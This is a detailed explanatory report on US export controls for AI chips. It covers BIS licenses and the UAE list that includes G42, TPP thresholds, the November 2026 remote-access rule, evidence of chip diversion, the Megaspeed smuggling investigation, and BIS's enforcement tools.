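# Enforcing AI chip export terms against a partner country, and how domestic politics changes those terms

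## What does a partner agree to when it receives controlled AI chips?

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train and run large AI models, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. The United States uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), its rules on exporting civilian goods with military uses, to restrict where the most powerful chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act. BIS began controlling AI chips in October 2022, chiefly to keep them from China, and tightened the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Controlled AI chips are those above the EAR's performance limits and the servers that contain them.

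Other countries want controlled AI chips, and the US government wants some of those countries to have them. A partner is a foreign country or company that receives these chips with US permission. The permission comes with terms about who may use the chips, where they must stay and how the owner must guard them.

Exporters need a license to send controlled AI chips to some buyers but not others. Until November 2026, they needed one for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any company, anywhere, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited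 a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a place, owner or use that the authorization does not allow. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a license if their suppliers report to BIS every month. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has a separate arrangement, described below.

### Why US rules follow a chip made in Taiwan

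A controlled chip can be made in Taiwan, installed in a server elsewhere in Asia and sent to a data center in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi without entering the United States. US jurisdiction over these transfers rests on the foreign direct product rule, a section of the EAR that brings certain foreign-made goods under American export law.

The rule has two tests. Under the product test, the chip must be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or be made in a plant where a major piece of equipment is itself such a product. Practically every leading AI chip meets this test because chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing tools. The destination test depends on where the chip is going and who it is for. In the October 2023 version, the rule covered chips bound for countries where a license was already required, and chips bound anywhere for a company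 whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, would have extended this coverage to controlled chips worldwide, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

A chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after it is sold. The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and "in-country transfers", which Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export* defines as transfers to a new end use or end user within the same foreign country. This last category affects partners most. A company in Abu Dhabi that transfers its servers to a nearby company may need US authorization, even though the servers stay in the country.

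The performance limits use a number that BIS calls total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 accounts for each operation being a multiplication plus an addition. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Nvidia's H100 peaks at roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, counting multiplications and additions separately, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length keeps a designer from getting under the limit just by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that.

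TPP measures a chip's peak arithmetic performance but not its memory, which often determines how well the chip runs a trained model. Some BIS rules also limit memory. When BIS opened a path for some chip sales to China in January 2026, it required a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). For whole data centers, BIS adds up the TPP of the chips and calls the total "aggregate TPP". The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12 million, or about 750 H100s by a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The TPP formula gives nearly the same number.

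### Licenses and their conditions

The narrowest form of permission is an individual license. The seller, or whoever is moving the chips between countries, applies for it and names the buyer, the end user and the goods. BIS can attach conditions when it approves a license. The license holder is responsible for meeting them, except where BIS directs a condition at someone else in the deal, such as the data center operator. A license therefore binds companies, and the partner's government is not a party to it unless one of its own agencies is buying. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a license without notice or consent from anyone abroad. US law also lets BIS keep license files confidential, so outsiders mostly learn the terms when Commerce or one of the companies chooses to describe them.

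Commerce briefly described some terms in November 2025 in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which announced approvals for G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi one. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips. The approvals were "conditioned on both companies meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS would monitor compliance. The statement doesn't specify sites, delivery dates, permitted or barred customers, inspection rights or penalties. Commerce also wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some of the details were still open when it announced the approvals.

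In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman called this a "vague mandate" and asked Commerce to publish the requirements, because chipmakers and data center operators would invest more readily if they knew the standard. Another reason to publish them, which seems at least as strong, is that if the terms are secret, nobody outside BIS and the companies can tell whether a given lapse is a breach. Because a one-gigawatt site needs roughly 500,000 chips, Soliman read the approvals as the start of a legal mechanism for something much larger.

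G42 described how it guards its chips to Semafor, in *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) and in earlier reporting. The company says it physically secures its data centers and builds them with only Western hardware. It separates the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder can't get in through them. It screens workers, visitors and customers, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites. It also monitors computing loads in real time, partly to detect a customer training a model large enough to concern the US government. A spokesperson said that G42 had built all this "to meet and exceed license conditions". That may be true, but G42 was in the middle of a license negotiation and had a reason to present its security favorably. Its account also doesn't distinguish what BIS required from what G42 volunteered.

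The terms of chip sales can be made public. BIS published its criteria for the January 2026 sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), including customer checks, remote access and a cap on volume. As a result, the public can read more about the terms for selling chips to China than about the terms for selling better ones to G42.

### Approval in advance

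Licensing every shipment is slow, so BIS has also tried approving the recipient once instead. From October 2024, a data center abroad could apply to become a "validated end user". According to Mondaq, BIS would examine the center's physical and cyber security, and suppliers could then ship to it without individual licenses. The operator had to report on its compliance and could move the chips only to another of its authorized sites.

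This form of authorization still bound the company, but it could also involve the host government. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State all had to approve an applicant, and they might ask the host government for security assurances and agreement to on-site reviews, as Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight* reported. In January 2025 BIS split the program into a "universal" status for building around the world and a "national" status for named locations up to a set scale. The program's general rules were public. One required universal holders to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS could also change those rules on its own. In November 2026 it abolished the data center program,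 as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) note. That ended the only form of company authorization that explicitly provided for promises by the host government.

For the UAE, BIS now uses a published list. The July 2026 UAE rule, printed as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register, keeps the license requirement for controlled AI chips going to the UAE but waives it when the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Three groups are there:

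- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify on that basis.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until April 6, 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries.

The list is public, so it is the most transparent of the arrangements about who may receive chips, but it is much less informative about what recipients must do. G42's entry has no quantity, security standard or address (the address column is marked "reserved"). The rule also does not mention the requirements that Commerce announced in November 2025. Those presumably still bind G42 for chips that arrived under the earlier licenses, but it is unclear from the published text whether anything similar covers the chips it buys license-free. Part 744 of the EAR, which covers forbidden end uses and end users, clearly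 does apply, because BIS stated in the rule that a place on the list does not override it.

The US government controls the list. A company that wants to join asks BIS for an advisory opinion, and the Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Defense and Energy, which had a vote on validated end users, have no formal role. BIS can amend the rule without advance notice or public comment, and the current rule took effect on July 10, four days before its formal publication. BIS explained that G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April date or apply again. Under the operative note, however, their authorization simply expires unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

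### Frameworks between governments

Besides these permissions, the United States and the UAE have a political agreement, a framework on AI cooperation signed in May 2025. BIS presents its July 2026 rule as consistent with that framework. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the press release for the rule, adds that the UAE had reaffirmed the framework's investment commitments, including a promise to match its investments with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. Neither the rule nor the release reproduces the framework's text. Only the two states together can amend the framework, but it doesn't itself authorize any shipment. BIS had to grant access by amending the EAR, and it can remove that access by amending the EAR again.

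A government could bring a claim of breach under treaty law only if such a framework is legally binding. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a bilateral treaty suspend or end it when the other commits a material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A breached chip license can't trigger Article 60, because the Convention covers written agreements between states under international law, and a license is an administrative permission that one government gives to a company.

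The May 2025 framework could in principle be a legally binding agreement, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were binding. The test is whether the text and circumstances show that the governments took on legal obligations. It is more likely that they made political commitments. BIS describes the framework as a "technology cooperation deal", mentions no treaty procedure and carries out the chip side entirely through its own regulations. This evidence is circumstantial, and the full text could show otherwise.

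Even under a binding framework, the UAE would not automatically be responsible if G42 let chips reach a Chinese buyer. International law does not automatically treat a company's conduct as the state's, even when the state owns the company. Washington would have to show that the UAE had promised to prevent diversion and failed, or that G42 had acted on the government's instructions. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Those ties could support Washington's case but would not be enough to prove it.

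Whether the framework is a binding treaty makes little practical difference to the United States. Article 60 would allow it to suspend a treaty, but it can already stop the chips under its own law without proving a breach to anyone. The informality does hurt the partner. If the framework is only political, the UAE has no treaty claim when BIS lets G42's approval lapse or adds new conditions. A country can also face consequences without having promised anything. In the November 2026 rule, BIS warned that it would look for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status under the EAR. That warning applies to Malaysia and Thailand whether or not they have signed an AI framework.

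### Four kinds of breach

A partner "breaking the terms" can mean at least four things, which differ in who did wrong and which text they violated.

The clearest breach is physical diversion, in which someone moves the chips to a country, owner or use outside the authorization, for example by reselling servers to a broker who ships them to China. It would also be diversion if G42 received chips license-free and passed them to an unlisted company in Dubai without a license. Diversion violates the EAR itself, and the violator is whichever company or person made the transfer.

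Remote access lets a barred customer use the computing power of chips in another company's data center, usually by renting it, without taking possession of the chips. BIS had previously advised that a provider of computing capacity was not exporting anything to its customer, and in May 2025 it warned only that training models for companies from China or other embargoed countries could be a red flag for military or intelligence uses. The November 2026 rule goes further, requiring a license when an exporter knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement still applies if the work is split across linked sites or if an intermediary trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, provided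 that someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

This control is in part 744, so it applies to G42 even though G42 is on the UAE list. G42 may buy 35,000 Blackwells, and renting about 2% of them to Chinese companies would exceed the threshold even if they were no faster than H100s. Because they are much faster, the actual share is smaller. The control also applies after delivery. If a data center starts with permitted customers and later takes on barred ones above the threshold, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a license. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from November 19, 2026 to get one.

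An operator accused of this kind of breach would have grounds to contest the accusation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over cloud access, and that Congress has not passed it. The law firm thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that an older provision has always covered data centers where a barred company uses more than half of the computing power. BIS calls this a "clarification", a word Holland & Knight puts in quotation marks, and companies that read the provision more narrowly are now being asked to report themselves.

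A data center can breach its security or reporting duties without serving a barred user, for example by skipping an audit, leaving a door unguarded or filing a report late. Some of these duties are public. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters must collect information on how a data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, so a failure to answer can by itself delay the next delivery. Only G42, Humain and the US government know the companies' duties from November 2025, so the public can't judge whether a lapse is serious or trivial.

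Finally, a partner may make side promises, such as the UAE's matching investments. The Emirati government is responsible for these, so the UAE could fall behind on them even if G42 kept every chip where it was supposed to be. Neither the July 2026 rule nor the press release gives an amount or a timetable for the investments, so it would be hard to say when the UAE had defaulted. The rule also doesn't make anyone's place on the list depend on them. But according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Semafor, Washington cleared chip exports to American companies operating in the UAE in October 2025, after the Emirati government had agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified size. A broken investment promise would therefore probably not violate US export law, but it could still affect the decision when G42's approval comes up in April 2027.

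## How is a breach found and proved?

To prove that a company diverted chips, investigators must show where the chips are and who owns them. To prove a remote-access breach, they must also show who is using the chips, which is harder because a data center looks the same whoever rents it. No single source of evidence covers location, ownership and use. The US investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, has drawn on several sources since 2024 and has not yet led to a public charge against the company.

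### What each kind of evidence can miss

The most direct evidence comes from an end-use check, an inspection abroad of whether exported goods are where they should be and used as declared. An officer visits the site, counts the servers and compares their serial numbers with the seller's records. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad to cover every controlled product, so they could visit only a small fraction of buyers. They also generally need consent to enter a building abroad. HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* (2026) describes the US check at Megaspeed as voluntary.

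A company can also fool an inspector. Around the end of 2024, Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. According to Liberal.gr's *Nvidia*, which relayed American press reports, a person close to Supermicro said that smugglers copied the serial numbers of the servers they had bought and attached them to other machines when they expected a visit. Five smugglers told The Information, a technology news site, that Supermicro's checks had not caught them. Smugglers who were caught are probably less willing to talk to reporters, so it's hard to tell how often checks fail. But a matching label is weak evidence, and even a genuine one shows only that the server was in the building on the day of the check.

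Sellers' records let investigators trace chips without visiting anyone. But Nvidia usually sells through other companies, so its records may not name the final owner. The November 2026 rule now requires exporters to keep records of their customer checks, which should help investigators trace chips further. An exporter that ships without a license must also tell the recipient that a later switch to a restricted use will need BIS authorization, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A recipient that has received this notice will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

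Much of the information in those records comes from the operator, who may have the most to lose from reporting honestly. But operators also have the best view of what happens inside a data center, since they hold the rental contracts and can monitor the computing loads, as G42 says it does. An operator's own audit therefore works well for catching customers who lie to the operator, but poorly when the operator is involved in the scheme.

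Customs data has a similar weakness, because it consists of what shippers declare. Megaspeed and other companies under investigation in Singapore had sent servers through the city to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere the companies had not declared. The police could not rely on the companies' declarations, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence* (2026). They needed records from where the servers originated and where they ended up.

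Intelligence agencies can learn things that never appear in a company's files, but these may concern people more than chips. US officials suspect Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation China calls groundless. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CNN reported that officials disagreed about the evidence that Chinese intelligence had recruited her. Resolving that disagreement wouldn't show where Megaspeed's chips went. Prosecutors may also be unable to use an intercept in open court without exposing how an agency obtained it.

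Whistleblowers and leaked documents can fill some of these gaps. Employees know which customers are real and which are shells. But an angry employee can be wrong, and documents can be incomplete. Reuters saw records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed from 2024 and 2025, which showed $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. The records did not show who finally used the computing power or establish that the hardware had reached China, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of the story.

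Software could check a chip's location without a visit. In one design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time $t$ puts an upper limit on the distance $d$ between them:

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, well short of the Chinese coast. Relaying the message through a computer in Malaysia doesn't help a smuggler, because the relay adds delay. Copying a serial number doesn't help either, unless the smuggler can also extract the key.

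A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be congested. A chip that never replies could be in Shenzhen, broken or switched off. The method is therefore better for showing compliance than for proving a breach, unless the terms require regular replies, which would make unexplained silence itself a breach. It also can't detect remote access, because the chips are where they should be.

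Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). As introduced, the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make location verification a legal requirement.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

Published figures run from tens of millions of dollars to billions, mostly because the people behind them counted different things.

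The lowest figures come from C4ADS, an American nonprofit that gets most of its funding from the US government. It searched procurement and shipment records for chips listed by name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Another $13.4 million of Nvidia chips followed a "consistent pattern" of routes through countries including Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025.

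These totals are low partly because they omit chips that smugglers declare as "computer parts". They could also include some legitimate trade. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so chips may be sent there for legitimate reasons, and Tom's Hardware calls this route technically legal. C4ADS found other reasons for suspicion, including high-value shipments with no recorded weight or freight cost and declared values that were round numbers.

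The Financial Times looked at the Chinese market itself. Using dozens of sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals, it estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, about 75 times what C4ADS found on its Asian routes over several years. According to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, sellers asked around $489,000 for a ready-to-use rack the size of a large suitcase, some 50% above the US price. At that price, $1 billion buys about 2,000 racks. If each held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard B200 server does, that would be roughly 16,000 chips, a little under half of what the US government approved for G42 in November 2025. This conversion is rough because the dealers also sold older models at other prices.

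Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimated that smuggled chips make up around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it. That share also depends on how many chips China makes itself and buys legally, so it could fall even if smuggling stayed constant.

Nvidia told the Financial Times that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which is hard to reconcile with the criminal cases since then. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments counted 17 defendants in six investigations, whom prosecutors accuse of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Charges aren't convictions, but they mean the US government now believes that smuggling is in the billions of dollars. The C4ADS totals are best read as a measure of how little of the smuggling appears in searchable records that name the chip.

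### The Megaspeed investigation

According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*, Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. It committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, imported them into Malaysia and built data centers around Southeast Asia for customers including Alibaba. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring of chip sales turned up suspicious activity. US authorities suspected that some of the chips had gone on to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

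Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) follows a timeline that Commerce and the Justice Department published in November 2026. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list, but the agencies did not say why. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang.

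Singapore had been running its own investigation since February 2025. Its Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed from the June check. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang that day and impounded her passport.

Megaspeed later said that US and Malaysian authorities and Nvidia had inspected it and found no evidence of violations. According to Legal 500, the US agencies have not identified the items involved or the rules that Megaspeed may have broken. So an outsider can't tell whether the June check found any chips missing.

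In August 2025 Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, emailed the BIS investigators to ask for a meeting. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, had allowed him to contact them. The investigators declined. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm*, relaying the New York Times, reports that some of them feared the contact could compromise the case because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the investigation. They forwarded the exchange to Kessler, who told them to keep handling the case according to the rules.

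Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that over the following weeks BIS staff had to send every request to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval (*Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, republished by Hindustan Times). They said that this rule applied to no other company and that staff were ordered not to mention Megaspeed in outside communications. In late 2025 the Justice Department, which was pursuing a criminal case, asked BIS to pause its own work.

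On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a license, usually refused, to receive controlled goods. The six include Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary and a Singapore unit of Alibaba. According to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of chips. Alibaba denied ever diverting restricted chips.

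BIS can list a company on this ground by judging the risk, without proving that anyone moved chips to China, which makes its delay harder to defend. It acted 17 months after inspecting the company, and Bloomberg's sources said it had enough evidence to move earlier. Other US agencies had reportedly proposed the listing before BIS acted. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said Commerce still had to explain why it took so long. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the department had delayed despite repeated warnings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed Lutnick, saying that Commerce "had the pen", according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. President Trump later backed Lutnick.

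A spokesperson for Commerce's BIS replied that the agency conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book" and that enforcement is at an all-time high.

The suspicion that Nvidia slowed the case rests mostly on the order of events. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* reports no evidence that Kessler told investigators to share information or change their findings, and notes that the sequence doesn't establish that Nvidia caused the transfer. If Bloomberg's sources are right about the restrictions on staff, those restrictions are the strongest evidence of special treatment.

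The Justice Department's request is a more ordinary explanation for the delay. Prosecutors often want regulators to hold back while they build a case, partly to avoid alerting the target. But Megaspeed already knew about the investigation, because agents had interviewed its chief executive, and the request came only in late 2025. A less discussed possible cause is a general pause in listings. Before Megaspeed, Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). For most of the 17 months, then, Megaspeed was one of many companies that Commerce was not listing. The listing came less than four weeks after the New York Times reported Alice Huang's close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, which suggests that publicity influenced the date more than new evidence did.

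The delay mattered less if Nvidia's own "no sell" list worked, because Megaspeed would already have lost its main supplier in June 2025. But a company's internal list has no legal force over independent resellers, and officials told the New York Times that the handover may have delayed efforts to stop shipments.

### Was it a breach at all?

Even with perfect records of where every server went, lawyers could disagree about whether Megaspeed or its suppliers broke US rules. Sending controlled chips to China without a license would be a violation, but a breach could also have occurred in two ways without any chip leaving Malaysia.

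Whether there was a breach depends partly on who owns Megaspeed. If its ultimate parent was still Chinese after Megaspeed separated from 7Road, every controlled chip its suppliers sent it needed a license under the rule for Chinese-owned companies abroad, in force since November 17, 2023. This is presumably why US investigators have been looking at its ownership as well as at possible smuggling. Control can be hard to establish. Singapore's police concluded that Alice Huang had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company.

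For about a year, exporters also had some reason to doubt that this ownership rule was in force. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement, for the main categories of AI chips, into its worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that system, which could be read as covering the ownership requirement too.

BIS rejected that reading on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and had never lapsed. Its promise of non-enforcement did not cover chips for companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. In BIS's view, a supplier that sold H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary in December 2025, for example, without a license or an exception had therefore broken the rules, even if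 its lawyers had said the sale was legal. "Until further notice", however, the guidance did not require "bona fide" data center operators to stop using or servicing such chips they already had, as long as they otherwise complied with the EAR.

The other possibility is that Megaspeed was independent of China but its chips were, in the words of the 2023 rule, "for" a Chinese company. The records Reuters saw include a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, tied to an agreement to supply computing power to Alibaba's Singapore unit. At about $3.5 million each, the systems were probably whole racks of 72 chips. If so, they would together have around 95 times the computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a license, based on the per-rack figure in National Law Review (2026). An operator would clearly need permission to rent that much to Alibaba today, but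 it was much less clear whether one needed permission in 2024 and 2025.

According to BIS, the 2023 rule already required a license if Alibaba used more than half of the data center's computing power. The wording gives this reading some support. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), written when the rule came out, describes one part of it as covering chips "to or for" such companies. The word "for" should cover cases that "to" does not. If an operator buys chips that only Alibaba will ever use, it is natural to say that the chips are for Alibaba.

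Evidence of how people understood the rule, however, suggests that they did not think it covered renting chips. The same 2023 summary says the aim was to prevent Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches, and does not mention renting. National Law Review observes that the rule never expressly applied the phrase "for an entity" to computing services, and it treats BIS's claim as retroactive lawmaking. BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act also suggest that it saw a gap in its rules. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says Chinese companies had been able to rent these chips abroad until then.

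BIS can therefore reasonably argue that the rule's text covers cases where a Chinese company used nearly all of a data center, but its argument that operators should have known this is weak. That matters most for punishment, because a criminal conviction under the export control statute requires a willful violation, and willfulness is hard to prove when the agency's own advice seemed to contradict the rule. BIS can still refuse future licenses or put a company on the Entity List without winning this argument.

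A company that reports itself, as BIS asks, comes close to accepting BIS's interpretation. It is also unclear what an existing operator is seeking permission to do when it applies within the 90-day window. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't say which prohibition these licenses would exempt operators from, or define the "significant" amount of computing power that triggers the duty to apply. The new control also doesn't cover chips in US data centers, because they have never left the country. Renting chips in Virginia to Alibaba therefore falls outside the text of the rule, though the same rental in Malaysia needs a license.

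### From a company's breach to a government's

A company's violation isn't automatically a violation by its government, so the United States would need separate evidence of what officials knew, what they could have done about it and whether they took part.

International law offers some guidance on proving what a government knew. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships. The court would not assume that Albania knew about the mines just because they were there. But it accepted circumstantial evidence, and concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania noticing. Chips are much easier to hide than a minefield in a guarded strait. A few crates of servers leaving a Malaysian warehouse are poor evidence that the Malaysian government knew about them. A data center with several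 hundred racks, government permits and a large power connection is better evidence that officials knew it existed, but not that they knew who was renting it.

To prove that a government tolerated a breach, Washington would have to show that the government had specific information and the legal power to act on it, and chose not to. Washington would also need to identify a duty that the government had failed to meet. Singapore says openly that it doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysia's trade ministry, in a March statement reported in Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment*, stressed that Malaysia honors multilaterally agreed trade rules. Unless these governments have promised more than that, they don't automatically owe it to the United States to stop breaches of US law on their territory.

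Singapore appears to have shown little tolerance for suspected breaches in the Megaspeed case. It opened its investigation four months before it learned of US interest in the company. In February 2025 it also charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said then that Singapore would not tolerate companies that used their association with it to get around other countries' controls (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*). Singaporean officials had also offered to help US investigations "to the extent our law permits" (quoted in Mondaq, *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*, 2025).

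Singapore returned Alice Huang's passport in February 2026 and let her leave with a warning and a ban on returning, although police believed she had misled them. Singapore says it lacked the evidence to charge her, partly because the United States hadn't supplied it. The police wanted information about Supermicro, the American supplier of the servers, which had given only "limited cooperation". They raised this with US authorities in July 2025, repeated the request several times from September, and say they received little. In a separate case, US prosecutors brought charges in March 2026 over an alleged diversion scheme. Shanmugam told parliament that Washington had not approached Singapore with information about the involvement of Singapore entities in that scheme, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026).

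This is Singapore's own account, and US prosecutors may have had good reasons not to share evidence from an ongoing criminal case. But Washington would find it difficult to accuse a government of ignoring a violation while withholding the records that government needed to prove one.

The most serious finding is that the partner government took part in the diversion. The usual legal test is in the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles cover conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls, and conduct that it later adopts as its own. Direct evidence might show that an official ordered chips to be moved, or that a government agency knowingly used diverted ones. In the UAE, where the national security adviser chairs G42, proof that the company's top leadership knew of a diversion could also prove that a senior official knew.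 Washington would still have to show whether he acted as an official or as G42's chairman.

BIS can tighten the terms for a whole country without any of these findings. It did so for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries in November 2026, based only on the risk of diversion.

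## How can future shipments be stopped?

BIS has at least seven ways to stop the next shipment of controlled AI chips, and none requires proof that anyone has moved a chip to China. They range from delaying one sale to putting a whole country under a license requirement, as BIS did to five countries in November 2026.

| Measure | Who decides | What BIS must show | When it takes effect | Review | How it ends |
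|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying a license application (§ 750.4) | BIS, with Defense, Energy and State | Nothing | At once | Appeal only after a denial | BIS decides the application |
| Letter to a seller (§ 744.11(c)) | Either of two senior BIS officials | An "unacceptable risk", or the Entity List standard | When the seller receives notice, even orally | The seller can apply for a license | BIS withdraws the letter |
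| Suspending or revoking a license (§ 750.8) | BIS | No violation needed | At once, without notice | Appeal within BIS | BIS restores the license or issues a new one |
| Removal from an approved list (amendment of the rule) | BIS | No violation needed | On the date BIS sets | The company can ask to rejoin | BIS amends the list again |
| Temporary denial order (§ 766.24) | BIS's assistant secretary for export enforcement | An imminent or likely violation | When issued, without a hearing | Administrative law judge, then the head of BIS | Expires after 180 days unless renewed |
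| Entity List (§§ 744.11 and 744.16) | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to see a significant risk | On the date BIS sets, usually publication | Written request to the same committee | The committee removes the company |
| License requirement for a country (§ 742.6) | BIS | A judgment about risk | On the date BIS sets | Public comments | BIS amends the rule |

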